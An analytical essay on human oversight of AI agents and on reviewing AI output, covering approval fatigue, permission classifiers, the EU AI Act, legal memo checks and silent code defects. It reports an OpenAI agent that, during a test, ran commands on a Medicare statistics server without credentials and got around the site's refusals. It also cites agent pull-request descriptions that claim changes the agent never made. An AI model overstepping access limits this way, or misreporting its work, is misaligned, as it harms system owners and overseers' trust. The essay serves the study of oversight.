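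By now, none of the three conditions holds. The software took effect months ago, it makes more wrong charges every hour, and the AI has failed to redo the work. Returning to a version from before the fault would lose months of later changes, and the old version may not be able to read records that the new one has created. The team can perhaps switch off billing for a day, but that is expensive. Then somebody has to understand the program and repair it by hand. This is a takeover in Bainbridge's sense, which the power to reject work in the spring only postponed. The people taking over have neither recent practice nor an up-to-date understanding of the program.

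The team is better off than a pilot because the code stays the same while they read it. But they did not write the program they must now repair, which leaves them worse off than many operators of 1983, who had run their plants by hand before automation arrived. A participant told Dhanorkar and colleagues about the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. The participant wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, but first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because somebody else had written it.

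Another participant reads and approves every line in serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Such reading prepares someone to take over later, which the power to reject does not. A reviewer who approves a sound change after testing that it behaves correctly has made the right decision, but she has learned little that would help her repair it months later.

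It is hard to say how often such rescues will be necessary. The participants' remarks concern small edits, and a difficult font change is much less serious than a billing system that nobody can repair. The steady rate of reversals at the company that He and colleagues studied is mildly reassuring, but the records end less than a year after the company set its target for more output, so they would not include repairs that become necessary after two or three years.

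### Supervising an agent while it works

An agent that edits a private copy of a program produces a draft that a reviewer can reject. But if an agent can send messages, make payments or run commands on a live server, each of those steps takes effect immediately. To prevent a bad step, a reviewer has to catch it while the agent is running, so the pace of the process matters again.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their supervising before that point. They set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They also planned with the agent, questioning its proposed design and revising it over several rounds, and split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. Participants said they did this early because it was better than changing the code later.

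Monitoring a running agent meant following its log of actions or its written reasoning, and pausing or stopping it if necessary. The participants rarely did this. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and the rest mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Once the agent had finished, they read the changed files, tested the result and asked for corrections. They talked about this review more than any other kind of oversight.

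Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the participants could do without monitoring because they gave agents small, mostly simple tasks that finished quickly. In other words, these developers had arranged their work so that they were reviewers and seldom operators. This sensible arrangement shows that people can use an agent without watching it continuously. But it depends on keeping the tasks small, and the researchers warn that longer and more complex tasks may need a different kind of oversight.

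The arrangement also encouraged a risky habit. Five of the 17 participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and judged the work partly by how good the plan looked. One of them reads the plan and looks at the end result, but doesn't care what the agent does in between. A plan is short and doesn't change while a developer reads it, so it is far easier to check than the code. But the agent writes the plan before it does the work. One participant said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, then a different one hours later elsewhere in the same project. A plant operator who read the target temperatures and ignored the thermometers would make a similar mistake.

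### Actions that no later review can undo

Mitchell and colleagues want people to assess an agent's actions while it runs, partly because many errors don't show in the finished output. (Passi is an author of both papers, and this one draws on the interviews, so the two are not independent.) They also point out that agents can delete files, publish private data or make unauthorized payments, which may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Developers cannot test for every bad action in advance, because agents are meant to choose their own steps in situations that nobody has listed.

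Only the point about irreversible actions shows a need for supervision in real time. An error that is invisible in the output may still be visible in the log of what the agent did, which a reviewer can read the next day. A payment to the wrong account has to be caught sooner, but the supervisor who catches it doesn't necessarily have to be a person. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response where failures happen too fast for any operator, and the same applies to an agent that can delete a database in a second. Two of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose also make live watching less necessary. One is to restrict what the agent may do without permission. The other is to hold back consequential actions until somebody has verified them, so that a reviewer can again reject them.

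An incident in Australia shows what can happen when nobody holds an agent's action back. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file there.

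This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. He also said the website had refused the agent's requests, but the agent had found a way around the refusals.

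Even if someone had read and rejected the agent's findings on medical spending that same afternoon, the break-in would already have happened. When OpenAI examined the agent's actions, it was searching old records, and there was no running process to take over. The damage seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so we can't infer from this case how often an ordinary customer's agent would do this. But the case is a clear example of work that took effect before any review, and the review would have come just as late if the agent had deleted the files.

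### Asking permission for every step

Makers of coding agents have tried to keep the reviewer's advantages by having the agent ask for permission before it runs a command. The agent does nothing until the user answers, so she can take her time and, in principle, reject each step before it takes effect. But an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

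The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why its coding agent, Claude Code, will ask most users for permission less often. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did no harm.

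Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often, they would still let more than half of them through.

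The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't measure how often they detect errors. But it suggests that people engage more with a complete proposal than with a stream of single commands. A stream of mostly harmless requests resembles a quiet instrument panel because the user still has to notice the rare bad command, even though she can pause the stream whenever she likes.

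Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experienced users seem to interrupt an AI agent instead of approving each of its actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports this pattern from an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, and Blockchain News gives figures from the study. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose from about 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones.

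The change of method alone would produce some increase in interruptions, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has switched the requests off has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And neither figure measures how many bad actions went ahead without an interruption. The increase therefore doesn't establish that experienced users supervise better by saving their attention for moments that matter. The study does show that the user's role changes. When she approves each step, she decides on work that is waiting for her, as a reviewer does. Once she relies on interrupting, she has to notice trouble in a process that is already moving, as an operator does.

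Anthropic responded by automating the checking. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a separate program examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the comparison with the testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so on this task their review would have added almost nothing to the program's.

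This is close to Bainbridge's advice for failures that happen too fast for people to handle, and it leaves people with the kind of leftover tasks she described. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may have spent the last hour doing something else. Unlike a pilot, the user can take her time, because the agent waits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Those are the most consequential decisions, and users of auto mode will come to them with less practice at making the ordinary ones.

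### A stop button in law

The European Union's AI Act also treats oversight largely as supervising a running system. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, but not most ordinary coding agents. Developers must design these high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes enabling the overseer to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

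Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

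A stop button is useless to someone reading a finished report, because nothing is running. But the article also requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A reviewer who rejects an output is disregarding it. She can reverse it only if its effects can be undone, whatever power the law gives her. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

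The term "safe state" in Article 14 is hard to apply to agents. A developer can stop an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, but the half-moved records may be worse than either the old arrangement or the new one. Somebody then has to finish the move or undo it while customers are trying to use the service. Like an aircraft crew, they have to stabilize something they cannot simply leave stopped.

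## What can a reviewer compare an output with when each one is new?

An operator who has to keep a reactor between 78 and 82 degrees can check the thermometer against that range. Engineers set the range before the plant opened, it is the same on every shift, and he needs no chemistry to see that 83 is too hot. In a batch process the right temperature changes as the reaction proceeds, but the engineers know the whole curve in advance, and Bainbridge noted that a screen could show the operator the correct range for each moment. A reading within the range doesn't prove that the plant is working properly, because the thermometer may be broken or the controller may be compensating for a worsening fault. But the operator still has a number to compare the reading with, which someone reviewing a legal memo or a program usually lacks.

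### Four checks on a four-page memo

Suppose a lawyer's client runs a bakery under a ten-year lease, and the landlord refuses to repair the roof. The lawyer asks an AI system whether the client can leave early. The system writes a four-page memo that cites nine cases and advises the client to stop paying rent and move out. Before relying on the memo, the lawyer has to check four things.

| What she checks | What she compares the memo with | Where that standard comes from |
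|---|---|---|
| The cited cases exist | A legal database | Published court records |
| They say what the memo claims | The text of each decision | The judges' words, and her ability to interpret them |
| Nothing important is missing | The relevant law, including cases the memo doesn't cite | Her own knowledge, or new research |
| The advice suits the client | The lease, the client's finances and her plans | The client, and the lawyer's judgement of risk |

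The first check is the most like reading a thermometer, since a cited case either exists or doesn't. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in US court filings into five types: cases that don't exist, the name of one real case paired with the reference number of another, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases cited for something they don't say. A clerk with a database could catch most errors of the first four types, but catching the fifth takes someone who can understand a court decision. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it.

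For the third check, the reviewer has no document to compare the output with. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls a missing case or fact an error of omission and points out that nothing in the output shows what is absent. He concludes that the only way to find such an error is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot be enough even in principle. That goes slightly too far. A lawyer who has handled twenty lease disputes may notice at once that the leading case on repairs is missing because she already knows it, though a newly qualified lawyer reading the same four pages would not.

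A memo can pass the first three checks and still give bad advice. The client may want to stay in the neighbourhood, or may not be able to afford to move her ovens. The AI system can take this into account only if somebody has told it, and the lawyer may have to call the client to find out.

Court rules are most specific about the easiest check. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires people to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings and make sure they contain no fabricated cases or other material. Under national guidance from the American Bar Association, the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. Williams found that the New York courts' rules and guidelines on AI call for evidence, such as error rates for particular legal tasks, that mostly doesn't exist.

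He also argues that a judgement about one generated document doesn't carry over to the next. An operator can learn something about how well a controller works from a thousand normal thermometer readings, which all refer to the same target. Researchers can also count errors across many memos, as Liu and colleagues did with citations. A lawyer can use the resulting rate to judge how wary to be, but not to tell whether a particular memo has left out the case that decides the matter.

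### Less monotony, more to know

Mackworth's half-hour limit on attention applies less clearly to reviewers when each output is new. He studied people watching a display on which very little happens, whereas every page of a new memo contains something the lawyer has not read before. She cannot review the memo by glancing up now and then to check that nothing has changed.

A reviewer may still skim a memo on a new subject if its form is familiar. The fiftieth memo may have the same headings, tone and confident last paragraph as the first forty-nine. Simkute and colleagues cite a study in which programmers facing many AI suggestions scanned for certain keywords or structures instead of reading each one through. If serious errors are rare, the reviewer also has little reason to expect one in the memo in front of her.

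The skill premise becomes stronger. Bainbridge wrote that the person monitoring a complex process has to know what its correct behaviour should be, which takes either special training or special displays. No display can help the lawyer in the same way, because a screen that showed the correct memo would make the draft unnecessary. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in the plant, where a computer able to generate the correct values should also be able to do the monitoring. That leaves training, and the lawyer needs more of it than an operator with a target value does. (In software, automatic tests supply part of the standard, but somebody must decide what they should test.)

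Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for faults that no simulator can reproduce, citing research showing that practice in recognizing known faults is not enough to prepare people for unknown ones. Her advice suits reviewers well, because nearly every output is in some respect a case that no trainer foresaw. The lawyer might trace each important claim to its source, ask what the landlord's lawyer would reply, and see whether the advice changes if one fact turns out differently. A programmer can try an empty list, a negative number or two users acting at once. These methods work on outputs that nobody has seen before, but applying them well takes knowledge of the subject. For example, it is hard to imagine a good reply from the landlord's lawyer without knowing lease law.

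### Haven't editors and examiners always done this?

People assessed new work long before AI, without a target value to compare it with. An editor accepts a novel unlike any she has published, an examiner marks two hundred different essays, and a judge decides a dispute whose exact facts have never come up. Their jobs would be impossible if reliable review required a target value, so the lack of one is not enough to establish Bainbridge's conclusion.

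But these people have help that a lone reviewer of AI output may not. An examiner has a marking scheme, perhaps a second marker, and two hundred answers to the same question to compare. A judge hears from two sides, each with a strong reason to mention a case the other left out. An editor can ask the author why a chapter ends where it does. The bakery's lawyer could get some of this help, for example by having a colleague argue the landlord's side, but that would use up some of the time she hoped to save.

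Expert judgement of new work is also less steady than the comparison suggests. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas were AI-generated, but one written by a person appeared in both rounds. The researchers did not know it would be repeated, and their two scores for its overall quality agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement). One person's score had to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility, however, hardly changed between rounds.

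Early research ideas are unusually hard to judge. The result is less relevant to factual checks, such as whether a court case exists, because a reviewer's answer shouldn't change in three weeks. It is more relevant to judging whether advice suits the client or a program's design is sensible. Experts can make such judgements about new work, but with considerable noise, even when a human wrote it.

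### When polish stops being a clue

Reviewers have traditionally used the look of a piece of work as a clue to its quality. Tidy code with clear names takes effort, and an author who made that effort probably thought about the logic too.

Suppose that half of the programs a reviewer receives are sound, that 90 percent of the sound ones are tidy, and that 30 percent of the flawed ones are. Among the tidy programs, the share that is sound is then

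(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

Tidiness has raised her confidence from 50 to 75 percent before she has checked anything. Suppose instead that AI writes all the programs, and that 95 percent of the sound ones and 95 percent of the flawed ones are tidy. The same calculation then gives 50 percent, so she learns nothing from tidiness. If she trusts it as much as before, she will be too confident about every flawed program that is tidy.

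This complaint from programmers is a main theme of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles, such as engineering blogs, filtered them for relevance, and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026 (1,837 threads and 1,263 articles). A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. It did this three times, once neutrally, once looking for harm to code review and once looking for benefits. The researchers used the resulting 4,838 labels to build, largely by hand, a theory of how 26 factors affect one another.

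One of these factors is surface plausibility, their term for code that reads as clean and conventional whether or not it is right. According to the theory, it makes reviewers look less closely and miss more. By contrast, reviewers who distrust AI code read more slowly and carefully, and seeing an AI system give different results from one run to the next can make them more distrustful. The researchers' own count of GitHub pull requests fits with growing caution. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that developers merged had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. The count doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed the code.

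Reviewers may also not know what the code was intended to do. Suppose a billing function rounds every price down to the nearest cent. This may be a mistake, or a contract with the customer may require it, and the code looks the same in both cases. The reviewer used to be able to ask the author. If an agent chose the rounding and nobody discussed it, there may be no reason to find. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers then work more slowly, because they have to reconstruct a purpose, and catch fewer errors, because they lack the original purpose to check the code against. Reviewing also becomes more tiresome. The loss is only partial when a person gave the agent the task, since that person knows what the program is for, even if nobody can explain the agent's design choices.

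The study is a good guide to what practitioners argue about, but much weaker evidence about what happens to code. People who write about AI on Reddit or company blogs are likely to be enthusiastic, annoyed or selling something, and an AI system may have written some of the posts. Many people can also repeat a claim about something few of them have observed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and describe their theory as proposed, not validated.

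Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, come closer to testing the claim that lost intent makes review less effective. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590, picked at random from people who comment on pull requests. Between 242 and 322 people answered each of the following questions about what had changed since AI-assisted writing began. Forty percent said they now met subtly incorrect code more often, and 26 percent said less often. For authors who could not explain or justify a change, the figures were 49 and 26 percent. But 31 percent said that reasoning they needed to review effectively was missing more often, and 33 percent said less often, which gives no support to the claim.

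Perhaps reviewers make up for the missing explanations by working harder. When pull requests were poorly explained, 42 percent said they spent extra time on them and 25 percent said they spent less, while 56 percent said they put more effort into verifying that a change addressed the right problem. These answers are opinions, and reviewers cannot report the errors they missed. But they come from people who were reviewing code at the time, and they suggest that not knowing the intent of a change may slow reviewers more than it reduces their accuracy.

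Descriptions have apparently improved. Forty-seven percent said that pull requests lacked needed context less often than before, and only 20 percent said more often. But a full description can still be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines cases in which an agent's description did not match its code. In 45.4 percent of these mismatches, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made, and in 22 percent it left out something significant. These percentages cover only the mismatches, so most descriptions may well be accurate. Still, a reviewer who judges code by its description has to check the description too.

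Reviewers also can no longer rely on the author's reputation to decide what to check most closely. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he used to go easier on people whose code usually worked. Now he can't tell how much of a change its author has read, so he has to review every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

### New outputs with familiar errors

A new output can still contain a familiar kind of error. Every essay an examiner marks is different, but many contain the same misunderstandings, and after a few years she knows where to expect them. If AI systems make a limited number of recognizable kinds of error, reviewers can learn to spot them and have less need for a target value.

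There is a fair amount of evidence that the same kinds of fault recur in AI-written work. The five types of false citation appear across many court filings. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from supplied documents, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. The main problems were false or wrong references, failure to deal with legal nuance, and incomplete, wordy or irrelevant text. Researchers labelled 600 rejected pull requests by hand for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) and found recurring reasons for rejection, such as failed builds, duplicated work and faulty logic.

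In the largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in three programming languages and had AI models write each one again from its short description. The AI versions were about half as long. Programs that scan code for known problems found simple, repetitive faults in the AI code, such as inputs the function never uses, while the human code had more of the problems that build up in old software. Improta and colleagues argue that reviewers learned their habits on human code and may be looking for the wrong things. For example, they may not think to check whether a library the code relies on exists. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the same classes of fault on a selection of 600 tasks, which suggests that what a reviewer learns about one model may remain useful for the next.

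But these methods are likely to make errors look more familiar than they are. A scanning program reports only the kinds of fault it has rules for, so a new kind would not appear in the count. Improta and colleagues also chose the 600 tasks because earlier code for them had many problems. Lists of rejected pull requests and false citations contain only errors that somebody caught, so they omit any type that nobody recognizes.

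The mix of errors also depends on the tool. Among the mismatched descriptions, 74 percent of those from GitHub Copilot described changes that were not there, while those from Cursor most often understated what the agent had done (52.8 percent). *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed runs of coding agents into five types and reports that the proportions differ between models. In the study by Improta and colleagues, AI code had more security problems than human code in Python and Java, but fewer serious memory errors in C. A reviewer can learn which errors one tool tends to make in one language, as an operator learns how a plant behaves, but her employer may replace the tool within months.

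*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It distinguishes errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary when it attempts the same task again, and finds that the varying share grows as models reason longer or take more actions. In one family of models, the larger ones gave better answers, but their errors were about as inconsistent as those of the smaller ones. Some of the models in the study are now old, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, where this variation is probably greater. Still, errors that vary can belong to a known type. If a model invents a different legal case each time, a lawyer can catch each one with the same search.

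Reviewers differ on how often mistakes repeat. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed complained that agents did not learn from feedback and so kept making the same mistakes. In the survey, however, 32 percent said that the same kinds of mistake appeared across pull requests less often than before, and 24 percent said more often. Less repetition might mean that errors have become more varied, or just that the tools now correct the common ones before a person sees the code.

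Even when a type of error is well known, recognizing a case of it can be hard. A lawyer who knows that AI memos sometimes omit the controlling case still has to know or find that case to notice it is missing. Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write the same 92 legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25 percent with early models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Knowing the common types of error therefore saves a reviewer the most work when the standard is easy to look up.

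### Standards that change as people read

Reviewers quite often change their criteria in response to the outputs they are judging, whereas a plant operator doesn't change a reactor's target temperature to match its current reading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models judge AI outputs. In the task the researchers supplied, a model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some of those criteria only by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

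Participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two at first insisted that everything the model picked out be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most items. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One of the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule also mentioned giving bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

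Reviewers often add a criterion because they have learned something. A lawyer may not realize that a memo should discuss the client's deposit until she reads one that does. Relaxing a criterion is harder to interpret, since the first version may have been unreasonable, or the reviewer may have become used to poor work. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same question about a study in which experts and lay people set criteria before and after seeing AI outputs. Both groups changed their criteria after seeing the outputs, and the researchers could not tell how much of the change reflected better judgement and how much came from fitting the criteria to the examples. They were more concerned about the experts, whose criteria are supposed to come from knowledge of the field.

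Shankar and colleagues studied only nine people, none of whom was deciding whether to accept work that others would depend on. But *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a newer tool for scoring text with AI, still takes it as established that people discover their criteria by working with outputs. If so, a reviewer can't realistically write a complete checklist in advance. But if she writes nothing down beforehand, she has no way to notice that her standard has slipped. The bakery's lawyer could spend five minutes listing what the memo ought to cover before she opens it. She can add to the list as she reads, but she shouldn't cross something off just because the memo left it out.

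## Who notices an error when no alarm sounds?

Most plant operators learn of a fault from an alarm. Bainbridge thought this was necessary because human vigilance is limited. Where an operator must notice an unlikely event quickly, she wanted designers to provide automatic help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". The second alarm would partly answer her question of who notices that the first has broken. She also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people rather than help them.

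Automatic control can also hide a fault from everyone. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour, so the level stays correct until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because gradual failure in a machine is hard to spot. She disagreed with engineers who admired "graceful degradation", the way a person under strain gets gradually worse instead of failing all at once.

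AI systems often fail in the way she warned against. A language model that has no suitable court case to cite may make up a plausible one, and an AI-written program may treat a missing price as zero and carry on. Other failures are obvious, such as code that won't run, but coding agents can run tests and revise their work until it passes, which removes many of these errors before a reviewer sees anything. Suppose an agent's first drafts contain 100 faults, and the agent repairs the 70 that the tests reveal. The reviewer receives much better code, but it still has the 30 faults that the tests missed. Each is a silent defect, an error in finished work that no test, warning or visible failure reveals.

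### A ship with five warnings

Operators sometimes face silent failures too. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket the next evening, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the position error to a loose cable.

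The cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed and ignored drift. The receiver chirped for one second in total, then displayed SOL and DR in very small characters on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. For the rest of the voyage, the autopilot steered by the estimate while wind and sea pushed the ship west.

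A second alarm should have caught the error. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the ship drifted.

The ship also had a depth alarm, which the crew normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB thought the correct setting might have given the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes' warning. The officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master had instructed, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, apparently without taking in the letters on the same small screen.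 Bainbridge's operators similarly wrote numbers in a log without noticing what they were.

The ship carried an independent Loran-C receiver, which finds a position using signals from radio stations on land. The NTSB concluded that the officers did not deliberately compare its position with the GPS position, perhaps because the GPS had been reliable for more than three years. Earlier GPS trouble had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so they took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. The investigators called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper for relying on the backup warning instead of the main instrument.

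Near the end there were other clues. An expected buoy never appeared, and lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer did nothing about these reports and told the master that he had seen the buoy. That was a failure of seamanship as well as of alarm design. Still, the accident shows that alarms don't protect operators from silent errors, so operators and reviewers differ in degree. An off-course ship eventually reaches land, but a program that miscalculates refunds can go on doing so for years if no customer complains.

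### Thirty-six programmers and a refund

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how often reviewers catch a silent defect. The 36 participants, who knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail. A comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in a task. Their instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and guaranteed nothing more.

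Participants found and repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the missed cases with a confidence rating, the participant rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up the charges on each customer's account. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges make no difference. The defective program ignored refunds as if they were cancellations, so a customer who had paid $40 and got $40 back would still show a total of $40. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the program handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, a participant had to read the relevant lines, or think to test a charge with an equal refund and see that the total wasn't zero.

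Nine of the 12 people who had this defect repaired it, the best result for any task. Only one in 12 repaired a program that merged overlapping class times in the same room. A single wrong comparison sign made the program also merge a class ending at ten with the next one starting at ten. Participants' average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

The researchers traced how far each person's checking got. The 43 defects that nobody repaired break down like this:

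| Where the checking stopped | Defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect, but did not repair it | 4 |

Laziness explains few of these failures, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did more than they had to. The most common problem was checking without a particular error in mind, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the last row people did notice the defect, so participants noticed about 45 percent of the defects rather than 39 percent.

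The share of their silent defects that programmers repaired rose with experience, from 16.7 percent for beginners to 39.1 percent for intermediate programmers and 57.1 percent for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that knowing how programs go wrong matters more than being used to the tool, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill.

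Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others find it. Participants also spent more of the successful tasks without typing (62 percent of the time against 43 percent), probably because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who judged diligence by the share of time spent typing would rate the successful tasks lower.

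Feedback seems to have helped too. Participants repaired 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their programs had really performed, and in the second round they repaired 51 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect correctly. Practice may account for some of the improvement. In ordinary work, reviewers don't get a list of the errors they approved, because no one can list errors that haven't been discovered.

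The experiment's design limits how far its figures apply elsewhere. The tasks were single functions, and the researchers planted the defects. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Someone responsible for a bank's payments might check harder, but would also have far more code to read. The design also partly created the contrast between visible and silent defects, because nobody could hand in a program while its checks were failing. The rate varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so a different choice of defects could have changed the average a lot. The 39 percent is therefore not a general estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, the share of defective outputs that she detects. The stronger result is that people felt about equally sure whether or not they had missed something.

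### Tests that repeat the mistake

In software, the obvious substitute for an alarm is a test. A programmer writes an input and the result it should give, and the computer reports when the actual result differs. Tests are easy to run, so a team can repeat them after every change, and they don't miss errors through inattention as a person can. But each test warns about only one particular thing, so a team with no refund test gets no warning about refunds.

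AI can also write the tests, and recent studies differ greatly on how many faults such tests find. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports the most favourable result: AI-written tests detected 20 of 29 real past bugs in Python programs (69 percent), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five (17.2 percent). But the comparison favours the AI-written tests, because the study concerns tests written when a bug is being fixed, with relevant context supplied to the model, whereas the human tests were general ones written without those bugs in mind.

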